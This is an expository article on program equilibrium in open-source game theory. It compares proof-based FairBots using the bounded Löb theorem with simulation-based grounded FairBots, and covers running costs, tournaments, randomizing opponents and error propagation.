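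The simulations correspond to a repeated game in which each round has probability ε of being the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, where a player has seen nothing yet and plays the opening action. Each level above it is one round later, and the actual game is the last round. A program at any level observes only its opponent's action in the previous round.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs match exactly after rescaling. Round t happens with probability (1−ε)^(t−1) and is the last with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), so a player's expected payoff in the last round is ε times their expected total over all rounds. When tit for tat plays against constant defection, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while the defector gets 4 and then 1. The first round is also the last with probability ε, so the expected payoffs in the last round are 1−ε for tit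 for tat and 1 + 3ε for the defector, as they were with the grounded FairBot.

The program thus has the same strengths and weaknesses as the strategy it came from. One is exploitability, which Oesterheld described in the interview as how much more the other player can get than you. The largest gap is 4ε for both tit for tat and the grounded FairBot. The same bound on ε also applies to both. Tit for tat deters defection only if the chance of another round is at least one third, because otherwise the opponent has too little to lose.

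This lets people writing programs use the large literature on repeated games, but only the part about strategies that react to the opponent's last move. That excludes grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Suppose an opponent defects in the first round and cooperates in every later one. In round three, grim trigger would still be punishing the first defection. A grounded π-bot in round three observes only the cooperation in round two, so it has to respond as it would to an opponent that had always cooperated.

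A program that simulates only its opponent also cannot play win-stay, lose-switch. This strategy repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so the program needs to know both moves. It could simulate itself too, but each level would then start two simulations, and if ε is small, they may multiply so fast that the program never finishes.

### Games with more than two players

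A program with two opponents has the same difficulty, because it can't simulate both of them at every level. Sometimes simulating one is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and a defector keeps 2 for itself. Each program can pick one of the others at random, simulate it, and copy its move.

Suppose that player 1 defects with probability q, and let p be the probability that each of the others defects. When player 2 runs a simulation, it picks player 1 half the time and player 3 the other half, so

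p = (1−ε)(q + p)/2, which gives p = q(1−ε)/(1+ε).

Player 1 gains q and loses 2p by defecting, so deterrence works if ε is at most 1/3. Player 2 may observe player 3 defecting to punish player 1. This isn't a problem, since defecting hurts everybody and player 2 doesn't have to know who defected first.

In another of their games, the punisher does have to know who the offender is. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can leave the others' payoffs unchanged, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and observes a defection, player 2 may be the offender or may be punishing player 3. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, it takes 3 from the victim and gives it to the offender. Cooper and colleagues show that the original grounded π-bots cannot sustain full cooperation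 in this game, no matter whom they simulate or how often.

### Running every program at an earlier step

Cooper and colleagues solved this problem by changing how the programs use randomness. They treat each program as deterministic and give it an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. A program that runs another program can then choose which numbers to pass on. Their version of the grounded π-bot works as follows:

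1. Count the numbers on the list before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is zero, play the opening action.
3. Otherwise, reconstruct the T earlier rounds. For each of them, run every player's program, including this one, on the list with some of its first numbers removed.
4. Apply π to the whole history, and play the action it gives.

Take ε = 0.1 and a list that begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T = 2 and the program is in round three:

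| Numbers removed | List begins | Round |
|---|---|---|
| two | 0.04 | first |
| one | 0.35, 0.04 | second |
| none | 0.62, 0.35, 0.04 | third (the actual game) |

The simulated programs in round two apply the same rule to their shorter list and simulate the programs for round one. In round one, the list starts with a number below ε, so every program plays its opening action without simulating anyone. Calls can therefore be nested at most T deep, however many players there are. All branches of a run stop at the same depth because the programs share the same list, whereas in the original method each simulated program makes its own draw, so branches stop at different depths.

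A program in round two can't tell whether it is playing the actual game or a simulation, because a list that begins 0.35, 0.04 looks the same in both cases. This corresponds to a repeated game in which no player knows which round will be the last.

Since π now receives the full history, grim trigger is easy to write. The program cooperates if nobody has defected so far and otherwise defects. Win-stay, lose-switch works too, because the history includes the program's own moves. In the three-player game above, player 1 can punish whoever defected first, and the other two can defect once anybody has. A defector gains 5, but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and another 3 because the other player stops cooperating. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this deters defection when ε is below 1/6, even if each program has only a private list of random numbers.

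If all the programs can read one shared list, the range of possible outcomes is nearly as wide as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets strictly more than their threat point, and the players can use the list to coordinate their actions.

The new programs require more agreement between players than the original grounded FairBots, which can have different grounding probabilities and need no common source of randomness. The folk theorem for the new programs assumes that they all use the same ε. If the list begins 0.62, 0.15, 0.04, a program with ε = 0.1 is in round three, but a program with ε = 0.2 stops counting at 0.15 and is in round two. The run still ends, but the theorem doesn't apply because the programs are in different rounds.

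The programs also have to take their random numbers from the list they receive, since a program that got them elsewhere would ignore the shortened lists. A program of a different design can take part, but Cooper and colleagues' guarantee that the run ends holds only if that program meets certain conditions. For instance, it must not run itself, and it may remove only a limited number of entries from the list before passing it on.

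Players still have far more freedom than with a copy-checker, but two people who write their programs without communicating might well choose different values of ε.

### Opponents that always cooperate

Like the proof-based FairBot, the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and so forgoes the point it could gain by defecting. Changing π doesn't help, because simulations of CooperateBot and of a cooperating copy both return cooperation, so a grounded π-bot that exploited CooperateBot would also defect against its copy.

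To tell them apart, the program would have to find out what the opponent would do if the program defected. A simulation has to give the opponent some program as input, as Filan pointed out in the interview, and it isn't clear which program that should be. If the program uses its own code, the opponent responds to a program that cooperates with cooperators. If it uses DefectBot's code, the test has the same flaw as PrudentBot's.

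An opponent can also exploit the difference between the test and the game. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does, then gives a short program that defeats it. The exploiter first runs its opponent without giving it any code to play against. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so the exploiter cooperates with it and passes the test. The testing program crashes because it has no opponent to run, so the exploiter defects against it. Fixing this trick wouldn't help much, because an opponent that can read code can always tell CooperateBot from the program testing it.

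The post's next attempt edits the opponent's code, replacing each call to the testing program with the result "cooperate". The testing program then checks whether the opponent could still defect. Inserting "defect" instead would check whether the opponent retaliates. But the edit only affects opponents that simulate. The testing program itself doesn't simulate, so when it meets its own copy there is nothing to replace, the analysis fails, and both defect. An opponent could also hide the call by giving the testing program another name before running it. Oesterheld suggested in the interview that the question would be easier to define if programs could run each other but not read each other's code. That would rule out proof-based programs.

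In a repeated game, a player can defect to find out whether its opponent retaliates. Oesterheld's example is to play tit for tat, defect in round 20, and see what happens. A program in a one-shot game has only one real move, but the method of Cooper and colleagues should make the same test possible in the simulated rounds. A policy could defect once in an early round, check whether the opponent retaliates, and defect from then on if it doesn't. The policy would also have to forgive copies of itself that run the same test, and the test would be informative only about opponents that keep track of the same rounds.

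### Is it wise to exploit them?

Oesterheld was not sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake, because somebody may have submitted CooperateBot as part of a larger scheme. Suppose a player chooses at random from a hierarchy of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, level 1 cooperates with programs that cooperate with level 0, level 2 cooperates with programs that cooperate with level 1, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot might be in the actual game or in a simulation run by level 1, which will defect if the program defects against CooperateBot.

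Whether exploitation is worthwhile depends on how common each level is. Defecting to exploit level 0 gains 1 point if the opponent is level 0 but loses 3 if the opponent is level 1, so it does not raise the expected score if level 1 is at least a third as common as level 0. The same holds for each later pair of adjacent levels. If each level is 1−ε times as common as the one below it, the condition is again ε ≤ 2/3. The hierarchy is in effect a grounded FairBot whose author draws the number of simulations at random in advance and submits a program with that many levels.

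Filan objected that most things in the world are not strategic in this way. Nobody designed his water bottle, he said, to test how people treat it, and people submit bad programs to real tournaments. Oesterheld largely agreed about tournaments. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries would do nothing useful and that very few would belong to a clever hierarchy. If all of that 30% cooperated unconditionally, exploiting them would stop being profitable only once at least 10% of all entries were level 1 programs. By his estimates, a tournament program should therefore exploit CooperateBot. The case for restraint is stronger when the opponent's author is known to have thought about program equilibrium.

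A program could try to tell the two situations apart, for instance by defecting against any opponent whose code never reads its input. Oesterheld thought this would help to win a tournament but found it "hacky". Filan worried that different programmers would write the check differently, so two programs both meant to cooperate might misclassify each other. The check would also make the program harder for a proof-based opponent to analyse.

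## What does each method cost to run, and has either been made to work?

The idealized FairBot considers proofs of every length, so no computer can run it. It should defect if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, but in that case its search through infinitely many candidates would never end. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because provability in arithmetic is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine in finite time, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

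If a program that never halts counts as a defector, the idealized FairBot would still play as intended, since it halts exactly when it finds its proof. But the players might never learn the result. If FairBot is still searching after a year, they may not be able to tell whether it is permanently punishing its opponent or will cooperate the next day.

A usable FairBot therefore needs a limit on proof length. With that limit, the argument for mutual cooperation may fail, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short enough. Critch (2016) solved this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* with a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length. A journal version followed in 2019.

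### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch measures length in characters, as one would measure a text file, because a three-line proof is useless if one of its lines is too long for any computer to store. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. The bounded theorem is:

If arithmetic proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then arithmetic proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

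The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough as k increases. A proof about k must contain k, which takes about log k digits (30 binary digits if k is a billion). It must also be possible to prove in arithmetic that a given proof is valid. Let E(n) be the number of characters this takes for a proof of n characters. Critch requires f(k) eventually to exceed every multiple of E(c log k), for any constant c. He expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n for real theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow every multiple of log k.

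To apply the theorem to two copies of FairBot, let k be their limit and let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both cooperate, so the assumption holds with f(k) = k. Since k outgrows every multiple of log k, the theorem implies that the two FairBots cooperate if their limit is high enough.

The proof follows the one for the ordinary theorem, with a count of characters at each step. It uses a smaller limit g(k), which grows faster than log k but much more slowly than f(k), and a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself: "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

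1. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. Arithmetic can confirm this in at most E(g(k)) characters.
2. ψ(k) and the confirmation together give p(k). If k is large, the whole proof of p(k) fits into f(k) characters, because g(k) is so much smaller.
3. By the assumption, p(k) is then true. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k).
4. Line 3 is what ψ(k) asserts. The reasoning is the same for every large k, so arithmetic can go through it once for all of them and then insert a particular k. The resulting proof of ψ(k) has a fixed number of characters plus about log k more.
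5. If k is large, this total is below g(k), so line 3 gives p(k).

Line 4 is why a high enough limit always works. Doubling k doubles the programs' limit but adds only one binary digit to the number the proof has to mention.

Critch proves that a threshold for the proof-length limit exists but does not calculate it. Below that threshold, the theorem does not guarantee cooperation, and if the limit is too low for any useful proof, both FairBots defect.

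### Two FairBots with different limits

Programmers who work separately will probably choose different limits. This is a problem because a program with limit n has the number n in its code, and any statement about the program has to include that code. If the first FairBot's limit is 1,000 characters and the second's is a 2,000-digit number written out in full, the first can't even state that the second cooperates.

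Critch's solution is to allow longer proofs about longer opponents. A program with limit k searches for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most this length shows that the opponent cooperates. He proves that for any two G-fair programs, there is a threshold r such that they cooperate with each other whenever both their limits are above r. Above r, the limits can differ by any amount, and the programs don't need to share any text.

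The allowance G(ℓ) has to exceed 6f(2^ℓ), where f again outgrows log k. Choosing f(k) = (log₂ k)², for example, gives G(ℓ) > 6ℓ². Against an opponent of 1,000 characters, the program must then consider proofs of more than 6 million characters. The allowance could be smaller with a slower-growing f, but it always has to grow faster than the length of the opponent's code.

### Finding the proof

The bounded theorem shows that a short enough proof exists, but FairBot still has to find it. Critch and colleagues wrote their programs in Python, except for the proof checker, which they assumed to exist. The search goes through every string of characters up to the limit, in alphabetical order, and checks whether it is a valid proof. They call this method "terribly inefficient" because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

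With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁰² possible strings of 60 characters, a length shorter than one line of text. A computer that checked a billion billion strings per second would need about 10⁸⁴ seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

The search can stop as soon as it finds a proof, but if there is none, it has to check every string within the length limit. Punishing an opponent therefore takes longer than cooperating with one. Against a program that always defects, FairBot would not finish its search before the end of the universe, even with a limit of 60 characters.

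Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If the programmer puts the proof of mutual cooperation first, both programs find it and cooperate within a fraction of a second. Real theorem provers such as HOL and Coq also use heuristics to find proofs, so they don't have to try every string.

Both improvements help with cooperation, but neither helps FairBot establish sooner that there is no proof. It can defect sooner only if the programmer lowers the limit or tells it to stop after a certain time, and then it will punish more cooperators. Putting a proof at the top of the list also requires knowing what the opponent looks like, because the details of the proof depend on how both programs are written. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and the freedom to write programs differently. A FairBot that checked one stored proof and then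 gave up would be almost as brittle as the copy-checker.

In 2022, Critch and colleagues posed the open problem of implementing FairBot in HOL or Coq and finding out whether two copies would halt and cooperate on an ordinary home computer. They conjectured that the copies would. They also asked how much the two implementations could differ before cooperation failed. This question matters more in practice because exact copies can already cooperate by comparing their source code.

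The modal agents of Barasz and colleagues can't run at all, but they are much easier to analyze. Filling in a table of possible worlds shows how two of them treat each other, and in the examples above the actions settled by world 2. An organizer could run a tournament of idealized FairBots and PrudentBots this way by accepting only formulas of provability logic as entries. But a player can't use the table against an arbitrary program, because the method needs a formula for each program, and most programs can't be translated into one.

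### Opponents too complicated to verify

If the limit on proof length is too low, a program can punish cooperators or spare defectors. FairBot defects against CooperateBot unless its limit is high enough to fit the proof that CooperateBot cooperates. CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects, so with a limit of 10 characters it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof doesn't fit. Critch and colleagues are confident that this proof fits into a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, and think that a hardworking undergraduate could probably write it out by hand.

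If a deterministic opponent halts, a step-by-step record of its run is one proof of what it does, but that record is at least as long as the run. A FairBot that relied on such records could predict only opponents that finish sooner than it does. Howard's program with a time limit has the same weakness. Löb's theorem gets around this by showing that there is a short proof of how another FairBot's search ends, even if the search itself may take more steps than anyone could write down.

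Few opponents allow such a shortcut, and the large neural networks that Cooper and colleagues mention probably don't. A network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each output, so a record of the run would take billions of characters. A shorter proof would have to exploit some regularity in the weights, which may not exist.

FairBot will defect against such a network whatever the network does, so anyone who has to submit one should make it defect too and get 1 instead of 0. FairBot's threat to defect only works on people who could submit a simpler program.

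In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asked what programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan thought the work on proofs models agents with good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs amount to proofs, in the hope that something like Löb's theorem still holds. Oesterheld agreed, but called this reading "more metaphorical". Under this reading, whether anyone can implement FairBot matters less, but someone has to show that the theorem carries over to beliefs that fall short of proof. Filan didn't know whether it does.

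### How long a chain of simulations gets

The grounded FairBot is far easier to write than a proof-based program. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives it in five lines of Python. The post's author found simulation more intuitive and considered proving the behaviour of arbitrary programs well beyond their own skills. Their main complaint about the grounded FairBot is that it can take a long time to run.

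If both players submit a grounded FairBot with grounding probability ε, each level of the chain continues with probability 1−ε. The expected number of simulations is therefore

(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + (1−ε)³ + ... = (1−ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.05, this comes to 19 nested runs on average, though about one chain in a hundred is longer than 90.

Deterring defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not require such a small ε. At ε = 2/3, the highest value that still works, the program runs half a simulation on average. It loses ε points per game to opponents that always defect, so halving ε halves that loss but roughly doubles the running time.

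The total running time also depends on how long the opponent takes. If the opponent calculates for an hour before it calls another program, 19 nested runs could take most of a day. A program that simulates a proof-based FairBot has to run that FairBot's whole proof search.

### Two simulations at every level

The calculation changes completely if a program runs two simulations at each level, for instance because it has two opponents. Cooper and colleagues analyse this case with a recursion. Let f(t) now be the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. With probability ε the program acts immediately, so f(0) = ε. Otherwise it starts two simulations, and both of them must end within t−1 levels:

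f(t) = ε + (1−ε)f(t−1)².

With ε = 0.1, the first values are 0.1, 0.109 and 0.1107. They keep rising, but never get past 1/9. In general, if f(t−1) is at most ε/(1−ε), then f(t) is at most

ε + (1−ε) × ε²/(1−ε)² = ε + ε²/(1−ε) = ε/(1−ε).

Since f(0) = ε is below this bound, every later value stays below it too. If ε is less than one half, the bound is less than 1, so there is a positive probability that the program never halts. The values of f(t) in fact approach the bound, which gives the last column of this table:

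| ε | Average number of simulations, one per level | Chance of halting, two per level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1% |

A smaller ε slows a program that runs one simulation per level, but it almost always stops a program that runs two per level from producing any output. In the two-simulation program, each run starts 2(1−ε) others on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the expected number of runs at the tenth level is about 357. Cooper and colleagues show that, under any rule for deciding how many simulations to run, a program may never halt if each run starts more than one other on average. If each run starts exactly one other on average, the expected running time is infinite even when the program is sure to halt.

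Raising ε above one half solves the problem, but then more than half the time the program acts without simulating any other player, so it can punish a defector with a probability of at most one half. That is enough in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma above, but not in games where defection is more tempting.

### Storing results

In Cooper and colleagues' time-step method, all the simulated programs read their round from one list of random numbers. This guarantees that the programs halt, but does not by itself make them fast. A program in round three runs every player's program for rounds two and one, and each of those round-two programs runs every player's program for round one again.

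With two players and T earlier rounds, this makes 3ᵀ runs, including the actual one. When ε = 0.1, T is 9 on average, and 9 earlier rounds mean 19,683 runs. Each extra round is 0.9 times as likely as the one before but triples the number of runs, so the expected number of runs is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite for any number of players if at least two of the programs have an ε below one half.

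Nearly all of these runs are repeats. The programs are deterministic once they have their list of random numbers, so a given program does exactly the same thing every time it receives the same shortened list. There are only two different runs for each earlier round, one per player. If the machine stores each result and looks it up the next time a program asks for it, 2T + 1 runs are enough:

| Earlier rounds (T) | Runs without stored results | Runs with stored results |
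|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 | 11 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 19 |
| 19 | 1,162,261,467 | 39 |

Cooper and colleagues prove that when results are stored, the expected running time is finite and polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest grounding probability among the players. This holds if each player's policy can process a history of t rounds in time polynomial in t. If a policy only looks up every earlier action, the number of look-ups grows roughly with the square of 1/ε.

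Storing results wouldn't help the original grounded FairBot, since each run draws fresh random numbers and may end differently. The programs inside the simulations also need access to the stored results, or they will redo all the work, so in practice whoever runs the game should build storage into the machine.

### Opponents that run too long

All these calculations assume that the opponent halts. Cooper and colleagues don't define payoffs for programs that fail to halt against each other, and they let a player choose a best reply only from programs that do halt. When they consider simulation-based programs in general, they also exclude those that loop forever after finding that another player has chosen the wrong action. Otherwise, a player could threaten not to halt.

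On a real computer, a simulating program has to stop waiting at some point, and the programmer must decide what it does then. If it cooperates, any opponent can waste time until the limit has passed, defect without retaliation, and get 4.

If the program defects instead, it closes this loophole but punishes slow cooperators and, occasionally, its own copy. Suppose that ε = 0.05 and that the time limit leaves room for 90 nested runs. About 1% of chains are longer, so each of two copies defects by accident in about 1% of games, and their expected payoff drops from 3 to 2.98. This loss is small, so the program still succeeds against its copy. Howard's time-limited program fails against its own copy because it has no ε clause, so its chain of simulations always runs into the limit.

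Always defecting after the time limit is harsher than necessary. By the deterrence condition, a slow defector gains nothing if it meets defection with probability one third. The simulator can time out only when it simulates, which it does with probability 0.95, so defecting in about 35% of timeouts would be enough. A slow cooperator would then get 2 on average, compared with 0.15 if the simulator defected in every timeout. The slow cooperator's author could raise its payoff to 3 either by making it defect or by making it faster and letting it cooperate. If the simulator defected against slow opponents slightly more often, the faster cooperator would do better than the slow defector.

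A simulator with a time limit has much the same problem as FairBot. It punishes opponents it can't run in time, just as FairBot punishes those it can't verify within k characters. But the two methods fail on different opponents. The simulator can easily handle a neural network that produces its output in a second, but it has more trouble than a proof-based program with another FairBot that runs a long search.

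### Fixed cost and growing cost

In the interview, Filan called simulation "a little bit wasteful". Two FairBots need only the time it takes to prove Löb's theorem and apply it, which he described as constant. The time for two grounded FairBots grows with 1/ε, and their back-and-forth simulation produces no new information.

Oesterheld agreed that it was basically right, but suggested a way to avoid the waste. Modern compilers analyse a program before running it and leave out unnecessary work. A compiler that recognized two grounded FairBots could skip their simulations, which do nothing until one of them stops. It could instead draw the length of the chain at random, take the opening action of the program that would have stopped, and apply each program's reply to it as many times as needed. Grounded FairBots open with cooperation and reply by copying, so the result is cooperation and the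 compiler doesn't need to draw the length.

The same shortcut would work in the game where each player contributes one more than the simulated opponent, up to 10. The compiler would draw a length T and output the smaller of T and 10.

Filan objected that such a compiler is checking for proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said it would look only for specific kinds of proof. That seems a fair defence, because the program doesn't depend on the compiler. If the compiler fails to recognize the opponent, the program runs the simulations and takes longer, whereas FairBot defects if it fails to find a proof.

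The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to find the proof. Oesterheld argued that simulation was more efficient because searching for proofs takes so long. Critch and colleagues replied that proofs can be more efficient if the search begins with hypotheses that would cut short the reasoning about reasoning. Both claims can be true. Checking a known proof of mutual cooperation probably takes less time than 19 nested runs of a complicated program. But if the program has to find the proof by enumeration, even 99 runs take far less time. Filan's constant is small only when the programmer knows roughly what kind of opponent to expect.

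### Programs in tournaments

LessWrong, an online forum, held a tournament in 2013 for programs that could read each other's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that simulated its opponent playing against one particular program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did. This entry is level 1 of the hierarchy described earlier. It cooperates with its own copy and halts after two nested runs, so it needs no ε clause. Like the program above, it fails against an opponent that recognizes the test program.

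*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that some of the 21 entries were fairly intricate, but that the three highest-scoring programs acted at random without using their opponents' code. Margaret Sy's program, which was biased towards defecting, won with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36.

This is weak evidence against conditional programs, because the margins were small and, with random programs at the top, another run might have produced a different order. But the result fits the deterrence condition. Suppose that a share s of the entrants defects against defectors and cooperates with cooperators, while the rest ignore what their opponent does. With the payoffs used above, a player who always defects gains 1 point against everyone and loses 3 against the share s. Defecting therefore scores higher than cooperating whenever fewer than a third of the entrants retaliate,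 and a single retaliating program can't change that, however well written it is.

In the interview, Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from "2014 or something like that", in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. This doesn't match the 2013 results, so he may have misremembered or meant another tournament. But the trick would work against any program that relies on a password.

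Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site. Players wrote very short programs in JavaScript, and a program that ran for too long was disqualified. Many entrants again used passwords. Their programs cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that meant "I will cooperate with you", and otherwise defected. Filan admitted that this doesn't quite make sense when examined closely, but thought it was better than nothing for people who couldn't fit anything smarter into the space. Some entrants wrote pretty smart programs.

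The contest's rules mattered a great deal, so success depended partly on things unrelated to how well a program retaliates. The length limit effectively ruled out programs that search for proofs, which, as Oesterheld noted, are very large because they have to contain a proof system. A grounded FairBot is short enough, but its running time includes its opponent's, so a slow opponent could get it disqualified. Players could also submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realized afterwards that the best plan was to enter two extra programs that cooperated only with one's main program, and to bet on the main program.

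Oesterheld suggested future experiments in which each player's program is a prompt for a particular language model. The opponent would see the prompt but might not see the model's weights or be able to do much with them. Proofs seem hopeless in this setting, since the output depends on a large neural network as well as the prompt. Simulation only requires access to the model, but with ε = 0.05, two grounded FairBots of this kind would each make about 19 extra model calls before choosing an action.

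## What does each method do when the opponent randomizes or makes errors?

An opponent may defect only some of the time, or only appear to defect, for three different reasons:

- Its author wrote a coin toss into its code.
- Its code calls for cooperation, but the machine occasionally outputs defection by accident.
- The program that reads its code holds a wrong copy, and so reacts to a program that nobody submitted.

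In a repeated game, players observe only each other's moves, so they struggle to tell a deliberate defection from an accident. Dana Nau and a colleague developed a technique called symbolic noise detection to help distinguish the two. A program that reads its opponent's source code has an easier task, because the code shows deliberate coin tosses but not accidents.

### Opponents that randomize on purpose

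In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld asked whether a program should always defect against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. The plain FairBot does, because it can't prove in arithmetic that an opponent cooperates if that opponent has any chance of defecting. FairBot therefore defects with probability p(q) = 1 whenever the opponent's probability of defecting, q, is above zero.

This easily satisfies the deterrence condition, but it is harsh. An opponent that defects with probability 0.05 gets 3 + 0.05 − 3 = 0.05 on average, and FairBot gets 3.85. A grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 defects against the same opponent with probability 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%. The opponent then gets 2.91, slightly less than the 3 that a full cooperator gets.

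The grounded FairBot runs the opponent once and copies the resulting move, without calculating the 5% chance of defection. The opponent then tosses its coin again in the actual game. Because the two tosses are independent, the punishment reflects the opponent's tendency to defect rather than its move in that game, and in 95% of the games where the grounded FairBot punishes this opponent, the opponent actually cooperates.

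### Proofs about coin tosses

Peano arithmetic is about whole numbers, so it isn't obvious how to use it to prove anything about chance. In an appendix to his 2022 note, Oesterheld treats a random program as a deterministic one that receives an endless string of random bits as an extra input. The lists of random numbers in Cooper and colleagues' programs serve the same purpose.

A grounded FairBot with ε = 1/16 cooperates outright if the first four bits of its random string are all 0, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The string has sixteen equally likely beginnings, so to prove that the program defects against DefectBot with probability at least 15/16, it is enough to show that it defects for fifteen of them. It does, because for every beginning except 0000 it runs DefectBot, which defects. For ε = 0.05, the program could draw one of twenty equally likely numbers instead.

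Oesterheld mentions a claim that is harder to prove, namely that a grounded FairBot halts against its own copy with probability 1. Checking a fixed number of random bits can't establish this, because the chain of simulations can have any length.

The counting method is enough to work out how the proof-based FairBot treats the grounded one:

1. If arithmetic proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. This is FairBot's rule.
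2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot. It either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates whatever the bits are.
3. So if arithmetic proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

FairBot therefore cooperates with an opponent that tosses a coin if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates whichever way the coin lands. Otherwise it defects, even if the opponent would cooperate either way.

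A programmer who finds this too strict can use a threshold prover, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least θ, and otherwise defects. With θ = 0.95, it cooperates with Oesterheld's 95% cooperator. With θ = 1, it is practically the same as FairBot. If it can analyse the opponent, its response function is 0 up to q = 1−θ and 1 above that, so an opponent can deliberately defect with probability 1−θ and go unpunished.

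Two threshold provers always cooperate with each other if no errors occur. The proof is the same as for two FairBots, except that "cooperates with probability at least θ" replaces "cooperates".

### PrudentBot against the grounded FairBot

Oesterheld's note works through an example of a probability threshold, applied to punishment rather than cooperation. The original PrudentBot needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. A grounded FairBot can't pass this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changed the test to "defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ". He kept the other condition, so PrudentBot still needs a proof that the opponent is certain to cooperate with PrudentBot.

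Suppose ε = 0.05, so the grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.95. If θ = 0.99, this probability is too low to pass PrudentBot's test, so PrudentBot defects. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability 0.05 and otherwise copies the defection. PrudentBot's expected payoff is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, and the grounded FairBot's is 0.95. If θ = 0.95, the grounded FairBot passes, both programs cooperate, and both get 3.

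The note is inconsistent about what happens when θ equals 1−ε, as it does here. The proposition's wording groups this case with the higher thresholds, where PrudentBot defects, but its proof groups it with the lower ones, where both programs cooperate. The proof is right, because the test requires a probability of *at least* θ. The note's main theorem agrees with the proof, stating that if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1−ε, then any two programs chosen from FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium.

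Setting θ close to 1 is a bad choice, even though it looks cautious. By the deterrence condition, defecting earns more than cooperating only against an opponent that punishes defection less than a third of the time. With θ = 0.99, PrudentBot gets 1.15 points instead of 3 because its opponent punishes defection slightly less often than the threshold requires. A threshold of one third would accept every grounded FairBot that can deter defection, without lowering PrudentBot's payoff.

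The choice of θ matters only against opponents that randomize. Two PrudentBots cooperate whatever their thresholds, because each is certain to defect against DefectBot.

### How an error travels up a chain of simulations

Now suppose that no programmer has written any deliberate defection, but programs sometimes malfunction. The execution error δ is the chance that a program defects when its code calls for cooperation. The figures for execution errors below are original calculations from the programs' definitions, not published results.

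Much depends on whether simulated runs can go wrong too. They can if, for example, the fault lies in the hardware that runs all the programs. Let d be the probability that a grounded FairBot outputs defection against its own copy. Its code calls for defection if it runs the copy and the copy defects, which has probability (1−ε)d. In all other cases its code calls for cooperation, and it defects by accident with probability δ. Therefore

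d = (1−ε)d + δ(1 − (1−ε)d),

which gives

d = δ/(ε + δ − εδ).

With an error rate of 1%, the results are:

| ε | Average number of runs in a chain | Chance that each program defects | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 50% | 1.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 17% | 2.66 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9% | 2.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 2.96 |

With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 runs, including the actual game, and each run has a 1% chance of error. A single error anywhere in the chain makes the program defect, because every program above the error copies it. The chance of defection is slightly less than 20 × 1% = 20%, because some chains contain more than one error.

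A small ε therefore spreads accidents and slows the program, but it also reduces the program's loss to constant defectors. Whether that is worth it depends on whether the programmer expects more defectors or more accidents.

Errors also upset the equilibrium. Suppose that one player submits a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 and the other submits CooperateBot, which defects only by accident. The grounded FairBot sometimes copies such an accident and sometimes has one of its own, so it defects with probability

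0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.01,

or about 1.9%. CooperateBot then gets 2.95, while a second grounded FairBot would have got 2.66. The best reply to a grounded FairBot is now a program that never retaliates, because retaliation passes accidents back and forth. Two grounded FairBots are thus no longer a program equilibrium, and a pair of one grounded FairBot and one CooperateBot isn't one either, because the first player could switch to constant defection.

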